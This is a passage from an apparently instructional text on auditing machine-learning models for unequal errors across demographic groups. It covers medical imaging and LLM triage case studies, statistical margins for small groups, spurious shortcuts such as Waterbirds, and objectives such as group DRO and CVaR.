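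In the United States, researchers use such gaps to judge whether admissions tests are biased. Studies reviewed in *Differential prediction for disadvantaged students and schools* (Mbekeani and Koretz, 2024) have found that Black and Hispanic students earn lower first-year college grades, on average, than their test scores predict. Mbekeani and Koretz object that these studies don't separate the characteristics of students from those of their schools. The résumé example suggests another reason for caution, because its noisy but unbiased score leads to predictions that are too high for the group with the lower average.

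### A medical case

Doctors diagnose blocked airways with a breathing test. If less than 70% of the air that a patient can force out leaves in the first second, the airways count as blocked. Many hospitals have an X-ray machine but no equipment for this test. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict that percentage from chest X-rays by minimising the average squared error. They then tested it on 3,273 examinations of 708 other patients from the same hospital network in Ontario. The hospital had no record of ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from surnames, which is unreliable for individuals.

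| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,054 | 616 |
| Examinations with obstruction | 60% | 31% |
| Obstructed cases that the network missed | 25% | 57% |
| Unobstructed cases that it flagged | 33% | 19% |
| All errors (calculated from the rows above) | 28% | 31% |

The overall error rates are only three points apart, yet the network missed more than half of the obstructed cases among Asian patients and a quarter of those among White patients. Fewer false alarms among Asian patients offset most of that difference. The researchers would not have noticed the problem from the mean signed error either, because the share of examinations flagged was close to the share that showed obstruction in both groups: about 26% against 31% for Asian patients, and 58% against 60% for White patients. An auditor has to count missed cases and false alarms separately to find the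 problem.

Nashnoush and colleagues note that the network was less likely to predict obstruction in groups where it was less common. The same happened with age. Among patients aged 18 to 44, 18% of examinations showed obstruction, and the network missed 70% of those cases. Among patients aged 65 to 74, 58% showed obstruction, and it missed 24%. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and call for tests at other hospitals before anyone assumes the results apply elsewhere.

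### Changing only the group label

Comparisons between groups of real patients are weak because the patients differ in many ways besides group. Some auditors therefore give a model the same case twice and change only the patient's group. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, did this with 120 real emergency cases, asking five language models to rate each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. For each model, the average error against the recorded levels differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the versions with Black and White patients.

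Even so, between 6% and 11% of the models' answers changed by at least one level when the stated race changed, and most of these changes made the answer for the Black version more urgent. With Meta's Llama model, 99 of 110 changes did so. Wang and colleagues also had teams of five copies of a model discuss each case before deciding, using four discussion formats. On average, the teams chose more urgent care for the Black versions in all 20 combinations of model and format. The average shift was small, at most 0.07 of a level, but discussion did not cancel it out because all the members of a team shifted in the same direction.

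This kind of test would miss the gap of 0.67 in the résumé example. The line 2x/3 does not use the applicant's group, so changing the group cannot change the prediction. The test is also hard to apply to X-rays, because nobody can change a patient's ethnicity while keeping the rest of the image the same.

A small gap between groups can mean that a model performs equally badly in all of them. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* reports an injury-risk model that failed to detect any high-risk players, so its detection rate was the same for girls and boys, and for younger and older teenagers. An audit should therefore report the loss in each group as well as the differences between them.

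### Error bars for small groups

Group losses are harder to estimate than the overall average because each rests on fewer cases. If a model makes 10 errors on 50 members of a group, its estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.11.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. For a margin of error of five points, the auditor needs about 250 members. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random test set would need about 5,000 people to include that many, so recruiting extra members of the group is usually cheaper. To get the right overall average, the auditor then has to weight each group's loss by the group's share of the population, not its share of the test set.

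The formula doesn't work when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A model that gets 50 cases out of 50 right could still have a true error rate of 5.8%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of making no errors in 50 cases.

Repeated records from the same people make the margin wider. In the X-ray study, Asian patients had 191 examinations with obstruction, and the network detected 43% of them. If these examinations were independent, that share would have a margin of about 7 points. But many came from the same patients, and Nashnoush and colleagues allowed for this with the bootstrap. They drew patients at random from the test set, with replacement, kept all the examinations of each patient they drew, and recalculated the result. They did this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 29% to 56%, a range about as wide as 50 independent cases would give.

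For Black patients, who had only 51 examinations with obstruction, the network detected 82%, but the interval ran from 52% to 100%, so the network could be missing about half of the cases or none. The researchers rightly call the comparison between Black and White patients inconclusive. They also tested whether any two groups were demonstrably similar, by checking whether the whole interval for the difference lay within five percentage points of zero. None of their 54 comparisons passed, although 41 showed no statistically significant difference. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report of "no significant bias", like the Home Office's, unless it includes the interval.

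### Many groups and overlapping groups

An auditor who looks for the worst-treated group has the same problem as a developer who picks the best of many models. Suppose 20 groups all have a true error rate of 20%, and the auditor tests 50 people from each. By chance, the highest observed rate will typically be about 31% and the lowest about 10%. If the auditor tests each group separately at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significantly different from the rest is about 64%.

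One remedy is to split the test data, using one half to find the worst group and the other to estimate its loss. This avoids the bias but leaves even fewer cases for the estimate. Another is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Nashnoush and colleagues used Holm's method, which ranks k comparisons by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were equal. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/k, the next below 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. Thirteen of their 54 comparisons passed, including the difference in missed cases between Asian and White patients. The difference between men and women just failed, with an adjusted p-value of 0.052. The two results should not be treated as opposites, since the network detected 74% of the men's obstructed cases and only 65% of the women's.

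Auditors can also use *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate toward the overall average, and further for groups with fewer cases. With the 20 identical groups, the observed rates would vary about as much as expected by chance, so partial pooling would move them nearly all the way to 20%. But it also makes a small group with a real problem look closer to average than it is.

People belong to many groups at once, so breaking results down by one characteristic at a time can hide a problem. For example, a population might have equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men.

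| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10% | 2% | **6%** |
| Older | 2% | 10% | **6%** |
| **All ages** | **6%** | **6%** | **6%** |

Audits by sex and by age can each find no difference even when two of the four combinations of sex and age have five times the error rate of the other two. In *Gender Shades*, the separate breakdowns by sex and skin type showed a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, compared with 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

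As characteristics are added, there soon isn't enough data to check every combination. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people in each, on average. Auditors have to decide beforehand which combinations matter most and recruit enough people for those. The X-ray study had too few patients to check many combinations. It compared ages and ethnicities separately, so its results do not show whether the network missed more cases among Asian patients partly because they were younger.

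### Why average loss barely registers group estimates

Comparing average losses is not a reliable substitute for examining each group, because a model with better estimates for each group often doesn't have a noticeably lower average. The statisticians Wei Wang and Andrew Gelman found this when they fitted models to 71 questions from a large American political survey, using each person's income and state, as Gelman (2015) recounts in *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance*. Partial pooling had the lowest average log loss on held-out answers, as they expected. But a model that ignored the differences between groups did almost as well, even though it was plainly worse at describing them.

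They explain this with a single group in which 40% of people would give a certain answer. Three models estimate the share at 41%, 38% and 44%, with expected log losses of 0.6732, 0.6739 and 0.6763. (Gelman's post attaches the last two losses to the wrong models, which does not affect the argument.) A perfect estimate of 40% would have a loss of 0.6730. Nearly all the loss arises because individuals are unpredictable, and no estimate of the group's share can reduce that part. Yet the differences between the estimates matter in politics. In the 2012 presidential election, Mitt Romney's share of the votes for the two main parties was 38% in Massachusetts, 41% in New Jersey and 44% in Oregon.

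*Survey Statistics* (2026) calculates that an analyst would need about 13,000 people in this one group to tell the 41% model from the 44% model, if the standard error of a model's average loss is to be half the difference between the two models' average losses. That is more than necessary, because both models make predictions for the same people, and much of the chance variation cancels when the analyst subtracts one loss from the other for each person. With this paired comparison, about 1,500 people are enough. The comparison is equivalent to checking whether the observed share is above or below 42.5%, so the analyst might as well look at the share directly.

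Some readers of Gelman's post blamed log loss, not the practice of judging models by their predictions. Gelman partly agreed, saying that in this case it makes sense to compare predictions for states instead of individual voters. In an audit, this means comparing each group's average prediction with its average outcome, with an error bar. The difference between the two averages is again the mean signed error.

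In *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO)*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) drew unrepresentative samples from 100 simulated populations of 10,000 people. They fitted models with different sets of variables and ranked them by how well they predicted individuals left out of the fitting. The ranking identified the best and worst models for estimating the population average but put the ones in between in the wrong order. Weighting people to match the population did not fix this, which suggests that the unrepresentative samples were not the main cause. Kuh and colleagues think the order was wrong because errors about individuals cancel when an analyst adds up the predictions. The best model also differed from one small group to another, so an analyst who needs good estimates for a particular group has to check the models on that group.

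## Finding out why a group gets worse predictions

Collecting more records from the group with worse predictions can close the gap between two groups, but it can also cost a lot and change nothing. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's expected loss into noise, bias and variance, which call for different responses.

Imagine running the same training program many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. The *noise* is the loss that even the best possible prediction would have, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. The *bias* is the loss from the difference between the best prediction and the program's average prediction. The *variance* is the loss from the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice. For squared error,

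group loss = noise + bias + variance.

Suppose the clinic's model makes separate forecasts for two groups of patients. In both groups, appointments last 30 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, so the noise is 16. For group A, the forecasts average 30 minutes and have a standard deviation of 1 across training samples, which gives a loss of 16 + 0 + 1 = 17. For group B, they average 27 minutes with a standard deviation of 2, which gives a loss of 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. Of the 12-point difference in loss, 9 points come from bias, 3 from variance and none from noise.

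| Source of the gap | Likely reason | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The feasible set suits one group better than the other | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has too few cases, or more varied ones | More cases from that group |
| Noise | The inputs say less about the outcome in one group | New or better measurements |

If the noise differs between groups, a model using the same inputs can give them equal losses only by making worse predictions than necessary for at least one group. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend finding the cause of the difference before forcing the losses to be equal. They object, especially in medicine, to making predictions worse for some patients when better data could improve them for others.

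### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how the loss changes with the number of training cases. Chen and colleagues fit a separate curve for each group, in the form

loss = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training cases from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows. The floor, δ, is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and consists of noise and any remaining bias.

Suppose a hospital has 400 records from each of two small groups, B and C, and its model has an error rate of 14% in both. The developer retrains the model with only 100 records from each group, repeats this for many random selections, and averages the error rates. In this invented example, the average error rate with n records from each group is 0.09 + 1/√n for group B and 0.13 + 0.2/√n for group C.

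| Records from the group | Error rate in B | Error rate in C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 15% |
| 400 | 14% | 14% |
| 1,600 (projected) | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 10,000 (projected) | 10% | 13.2% |

More records would help group B a lot and group C very little, although their current error rates are the same. These projections are less certain in practice, because the floor is hard to estimate when the first term still makes up most of the loss.

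The developer can fit a more flexible model to find out whether a high floor comes from bias or noise. Noise is the same for every model that uses the same inputs, so any drop in the floor is a reduction in bias. If no model lowers the floor, the cause is probably noise. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that measuring bias or noise directly would require the best possible classifier, which developers usually do not have. They can instead measure something new about a small sample of people and see whether it improves the predictions.

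Chen and colleagues tried this analysis on 32,561 census records, using a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned that much and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in miss rates by 40%, and the fitted curves suggested that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women. The projected gap with unlimited data was about 8 points here, so more data would hardly change it.

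That made noise a plausible cause, but estimates of it disagreed. One method put the lowest achievable error rate between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Another put it at no more than 4% for men, so at least one method was wrong. A breakdown by occupation was more useful. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, a much larger gap than in other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that more detailed job categories might help there, but they did not test this.

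A small group does not always have the worst predictions. In one study that used clinical notes from 25,879 patients to predict deaths in intensive care, the loss was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4% of the total and white patients made up 70.8%.

### A different mix of cases

Two groups can have different error rates even if a model is equally accurate on each kind of case in both. Suppose a model detects 90% of large fractures and 60% of hairline fractures in both groups. If 80% of group A's fractures are large and the rest are hairline, the model detects 84% of that group's fractures. If only 20% of group B's fractures are large, it detects 66% of that group's.

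*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every demographic group. In the fracture example, a balanced sample would show no gap. Patients in group B would still have more missed fractures, but the hospital would know to work on detecting hairline fractures, which would help patients in both groups.

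A statistical model can also separate the effects of overlapping characteristics. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* did this for mammograms, where race, age, breast density and the type of abnormality are related. With the other factors taken into account, the network was more likely to miss architectural distortion, a change in the normal pattern of breast tissue. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, though density affected false alarms.

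### Noisy measurements

If one group's measurements are less accurate, for instance because its hospital has older equipment, predictions for that group will usually be worse. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that predictions can be worse for one group even when the measurement error is equally large for everyone, as in the résumé example.

In their worked example, a model predicts a quantity from a noisy measurement of it, such as a student's knowledge from an exam score. The larger group has two-thirds of the students, and their knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The smaller group has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The measurement error has a variance of 1 in both groups. The variance of knowledge across all students is 8/3, so the best line has a slope of (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11. Its predictions are on average 0.55 too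 low for the smaller group and 0.27 too high for the larger group.

The gap in mean signed error equals the difference between the group means times the share of the measurement's variance that is due to error. Here it is 3 × 3/11, or 0.82. The expected squared error is 0.90 for the smaller group and 0.64 for the larger one. The two groups' expected squared errors were equal in the résumé example only because the groups had the same size and variance.

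A developer can test whether random measurement error is the cause by measuring some people twice. Averaging two independent exam scores halves the variance of the measurement error, which would reduce the gap in mean signed error from 0.82 to 0.47. If the gap doesn't change, random measurement error is probably not the cause.

Khani and Liang also added noise to real data. The noise widened the gap between groups in predictions of school grades and of crime rates in US communities, but had no effect on predictions of law students' grades, where the two groups had similar means and variances. Telling the model which group each person belongs to can remove the gap in mean signed error, but the model then adapts more slowly if the groups later become alike. The gap disappears only gradually, whereas it disappears immediately for a model that ignores group.

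### Shortcuts

A *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, is a feature that goes with the right answer in most training cases but does not determine it. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training set, about 95% of each type appear on the matching background, according to the counts in *ExMap* (2024).

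| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on average loss. It fitted every training image and got 97.3% of test images right on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% on average and 70.7% in the worst group for ordinary training, so worst-group accuracy depends considerably on the set-up.

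Average-loss training favours the background because of these counts. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. One that used only the bird and got 90% right in every group would make twice as many errors. The background classifier therefore has the lower average loss, even though it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong.

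The same happens when a model uses both clues. Suppose a blurry bird has a shape that is ten times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. On land, the training set has 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, so the odds that this bird is a waterbird are 560 to 3,498, a probability of 14%. The model that minimises expected loss would call it a landbird. On water, the model would give the same shape a 98% probability of being a waterbird. These probabilities are correct as long as birds keep appearing on the same backgrounds. If half of each type appeared on each background, the blurry bird would have about a 75% probability of being a waterbird, even on land.

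Comparing training and test results for each group shows how the model dealt with the exceptions. With standard settings, the network classified all the training images in its worst group correctly but only 60.0% of the test images, so it had memorised exceptions without learning to recognise similar ones. With much stronger weight decay, it could not memorise them, and it classified only 35.7% of that group's training images and 21.3% of its test images correctly. Its average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

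Waterbirds uses artificial images of pasted birds, but the same problem occurs with unaltered photographs. A model trained in the ordinary way to identify blond hair in celebrity portraits had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Researchers still use Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on the original dataset and on a version with corrected labels.

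### Do larger networks make the problem worse?

A network large enough to fit every training case can use a shortcut for most of them and memorise the rest. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training favours solutions that require less memorising. A Waterbirds model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise about 480 if it would otherwise get 10% of the images wrong. In the paper's simplified model, memorising a case requires larger coefficients, and training favours the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients.

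Their experiments weighted the groups so that a small one counted as much as a large one. On the blond-hair task, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the largest networks had more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit every image had at least 42.4%. In simulations, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size.

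Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every network size, so the larger networks mainly lost the benefit of the weighting. These results therefore do not show that a larger network makes ordinary training worse for small groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training on a wider range of image and language models and found that larger models did not worsen predictions for the worst group. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically for regression with random features, but found exceptions.

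| Source | Setting | Effect of a larger model on the worst-served or minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Small groups given extra weight | Worse once the model can fit every case |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary training, pre-trained networks | Better on Waterbirds and a language task, little change on celebrity portraits |
| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary training, networks trained from scratch | Little change |
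| Maity and colleagues | Ordinary training, random-feature regression | Better or unchanged |
| Maity and colleagues | Ordinary training, linear regression with little noise | Worse |
| Maity and colleagues | Ordinary training, random-feature classification | Better if the groups' patterns are similar, worse if they oppose each other |

Part of the improvement that Pham and colleagues found may come from pre-training, in which a network first learns from a different and usually larger dataset. Pre-training could teach the network features of the birds themselves, but Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation. The theory is less relevant to Waterbirds than its title suggests, because it assumes that both groups have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in how the inputs relate to the outcome, whereas the Waterbirds groups have different backgrounds.

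A developer who uses ordinary training therefore has little reason to choose a smaller network to help a small group. A developer who gives small groups extra weight should compare the worst-group loss of several network sizes on held-out data. Maity and colleagues also warn against relying on a larger model as a fix, since the minority's loss can remain high.

### Groups that nobody labelled

All these checks require knowing which group each case belongs to. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined failures in groups that the labels did not distinguish. Their clearest example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

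A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was 0.87, and 80% of the cases had a drain. The network was therefore much better at detecting pneumothorax in treated patients than in untreated patients, for whom it can be life-threatening.

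Another way to find such groups is to list the important types of case in advance and label them in the test set. A network tested this way on hip fractures detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The second figure is imprecise because there were just 38 subtle fractures. Listing types also takes expert time and misses any type that nobody thought of.

Large groups can also get worse predictions. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, degenerative joint disease accounted for 43% of the abnormal cases, yet the network's AUC was 0.76 for that disease and 0.91 overall. The original labels marked only 60% of the cases with that disease as abnormal. Collecting more X-rays with equally poor labels would not fix this problem, so the developer should have experts relabel a sample before paying for more data.

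Computers can do part of the search by clustering cases with similar features in the network and comparing the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. But the same method barely separated the known types in the bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a possible reason. Training makes networks ignore details irrelevant to the diagnosis, so small differences in how a machine took the image may barely affect the features used for clustering, even if they cause errors. Hospital records often omit those differences too.

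A cluster with many errors shows where the model fails but not why, so *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) ran further tests after its automatic search. Its pneumothorax models were more confident when an X-ray showed a drain, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. To check whether drains explained the difference in accuracy between men and women, the researchers compared accuracy on the usual test set with accuracy on one in which equal shares of men and women had drains.

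In cancer pathology, the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* notes that such failures often appear only when auditors break results down by tumour grade, earlier treatment, specimen type or scanner.

### When badly served users leave

A gap can also grow because a model's errors change its future training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a service that regularly retrains its model on data from its current users. Some users leave after each round, and more leave from groups with a higher loss. If a group has λ users and an expected loss of R, its size in the next round is

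λ × ν(R) + b,

where ν(R) is the share of users who stay and b is the number of new users.

Suppose a gym sets its temperature to minimise the average squared difference from what its members prefer. Initially, 600 members prefer 21°C and 400 prefer 19°C, so the best setting is the mean, 20.2°C. The loss is 0.8² = 0.64 for the first group and 1.2² = 1.44 for the second. If the share of each group that stays is e^(−R), where R is the group's loss, the gym keeps 53% of the first group and 24% of the second. Each group then gains 100 new members, and the gym recalculates the temperature.

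| Round | Prefer 21°C | Prefer 19°C | Setting | Loss, 21°C group | Loss, 19°C group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 20.20°C | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 416 | 195 | 20.36°C | 0.41 | 1.86 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 377 | 130 | 20.49°C | 0.26 | 2.21 | 0.76 |

Over two rounds of departures, the share of members who prefer 19°C falls from 40% to 26%, and their loss rises by about half. But the overall average loss falls from 0.96 to 0.76, partly because many of the least satisfied members have left. A manager who watched only the average would think the gym was improving.

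Groups that start out equal can still become unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues show that an even split is unstable with this loss and this retention rule. In the gym example, a small imbalance would grow by about 10% per round. They also simulated a classification task in which two groups began with the same size and similar accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. Whether this happens depends on how strongly losses affect departures and how much an improvement for one group harms the other. If a model can serve both groups well at once, the loop may not start.

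The evidence from people is more limited. Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 crowdworkers to retype tweets in one of the two varieties and say whether they would keep using the system, and used the answers to simulate how the user groups would change. The workers did not necessarily speak the variety they were typing, and those who said they would stop using the system might not have left. The study makes the loop plausible but does not show that it happens in a real service.

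An auditor can look for the loop by tracking each group's size, loss and departures over time, and by asking people why they left, since the remedy depends on the reason. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that equalising the groups' losses can keep their shares stable if high loss drives people away. If people leave for another reason, such as being turned down for a loan, equalising losses may not stop one group from shrinking.

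## Replacing the average with another objective

Better data or a more flexible model can improve predictions for one group without harming another. A developer can also change the objective and accept a higher average loss in exchange for something else, usually a lower loss for the group with the worst predictions.

### Five alternatives

The mildest change is a *reweighted average*,

Σ w_g R_g(θ),

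where R_g(θ) is the expected loss of model θ in group g and the developer chooses the weights w_g, which add up to 1. If the weights equal the groups' shares of the population, this is the ordinary expected loss.

*Worst-group loss* is the largest of the group losses,

max over g of R_g(θ).

The worst-group loss is also the highest average loss that any mixture of the groups could produce, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. A low worst-group loss therefore guarantees a low average however the groups' shares change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for patients grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered, because those combinations change with clinical practice.

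The *tail average*, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), needs no group labels. It is the average loss over the worst share α of cases,

min over b of { b + E[max(ℓ − b, 0)]/α },

where ℓ is the loss on one case and the best b is the loss at the edge of the tail. No part of the population that makes up at least a share α can have a higher average loss than this, so a low tail average covers every group of that size, including groups that nobody has labelled.

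*Tilted loss* is

(1/t) ln E[e^(tℓ)],

where the developer chooses t > 0. Minimising it gives each case a weight proportional to e^(tℓ), so cases with a high loss count for more. It is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero, and approaches the largest loss of any case as t grows.

*Worst-group excess* is

max over g of { R_g(θ) − R*_g },

where R*_g is the lowest loss that any model in the feasible set attains for group g. It measures how much each group loses by sharing a model with the others.

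### One prediction for everyone

Suppose 90% of cases have outcome 0, 10% have outcome 1, and the inputs give no way to distinguish them. The model must then predict the same number c for every case. If the cases are grouped by outcome, the squared-error losses of the two groups are c² and (1 − c)².

| Objective | Prediction | Loss, outcome 0 | Loss, outcome 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
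| Average | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Tail average, worst 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Reweighted average, weight 0.3 on outcome 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Tilted loss, t = 5 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Tail average, worst 10% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst-group excess | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If outcome 1 has weight w, the loss from predicting c is (1 − w)c² + w(1 − c)², which is smallest at c = w. Each objective in the table therefore amounts to a choice of w. For example, the worst half of the cases consists of all the cases with outcome 1 (10% of the population) and some of those with outcome 0 (40% of the population), so w is 0.2. The worst 10% consists only of cases with outcome 1 if the prediction is below 0.5, and only of cases with outcome 0 if it is above 0.5, so the best prediction is 0.5.

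Worst-group excess agrees with worst-group loss here because each group's best attainable loss is zero. They differ when one group is noisier. Suppose a clinic must use one forecast for two groups of patients. Appointments average 20 minutes with a variance of 4 in group A, and 30 minutes with a variance of 64 in group B. A forecast of c minutes has a loss of 4 + (c − 20)² in group A and 64 + (c − 30)² in group B. Minimizing worst-group loss gives a forecast of 28 minutes, where both losses are 68. Minimizing worst-group excess gives 25 minutes, where the losses are 29 and 89, each 25 above that group's minimum. If the variance in group B were 104 or more, minimizing worst-group loss would give 30 minutes, the best forecast for group B, even though it is 10 minutes above group A's average.

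Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study the same difference for least squares when the whole data distribution may shift slightly. They prove that minimising the worst-case loss can make the excess loss much larger than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions, and that minimising the worst-case excess loss avoids this.

Developers usually do not know R*_g. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), which credits the objective to Agarwal and Zhang, estimates R*_g by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one. For a small group, the lowest loss on the training sample tends to fall below R*_g, so the estimated excess tends to be too high.

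### Group DRO step by step

Researchers call the minimisation of worst-group loss *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not work directly, because a few random cases do not show which group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight, and adjust the weights and the model together. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

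1. Draw a case from one of the groups and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Move the model's parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss on that case, multiplied by the group's weight.

A group with high losses gradually gains weight, so its cases change the parameters more. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

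*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that fully retrains the model in each round and is easier to follow by hand. The table shows this version applied to the constant prediction, with η = 1 and starting weights equal to the groups' shares.

| Round | Weight on outcome 1 | Prediction | Loss, outcome 0 | Loss, outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
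| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The prediction approaches 0.5, where the two losses are equal and the weights stop changing. For K groups and losses between 0 and 1, Diana and colleagues prove that ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst-group loss within ε of its minimum. With ten groups and ε = 0.05, that is 461 rounds. The proof assumes that every round finds the model with the lowest weighted loss, which is realistic for linear regression but not for neural networks.

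In this example, a fixed weight of one half on each group would have given the same answer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the parameters. But common choices, such as equal weights, may be wrong, and finding the right weights is as hard as the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are only three models to choose from, whose losses in two groups are 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. The third model has the lowest worst-group loss. But whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted average of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted average never selects the third.

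Diana and colleagues also allow choosing a model at random for each prediction. Tossing a coin between the first two models gives both groups an expected loss of 0.5, but two people with identical records can then get different predictions.

### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A network that fits every training case has a training loss near zero in every group, so it has minimised both the average and the worst-group loss on the training data. Changing the weights in the objective then has almost no effect, because hardly any errors are left to correct. The network's errors on new cases come from the generalisation gap, which is much larger for small groups.

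Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where a model can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the type of bird, and on the blond-hair task with celebrity portraits. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | Portraits, ordinary training | Portraits, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
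| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopping early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on the portraits and a moderate difference on Waterbirds. With strong weight decay, neither method could fit every training image, so the objective determined which images the network got wrong. On Waterbirds, the network trained on average loss got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, and the one trained with group DRO got 97.5%. Weight decay also shrank the generalisation gaps, so most of this advantage carried over to the test images.

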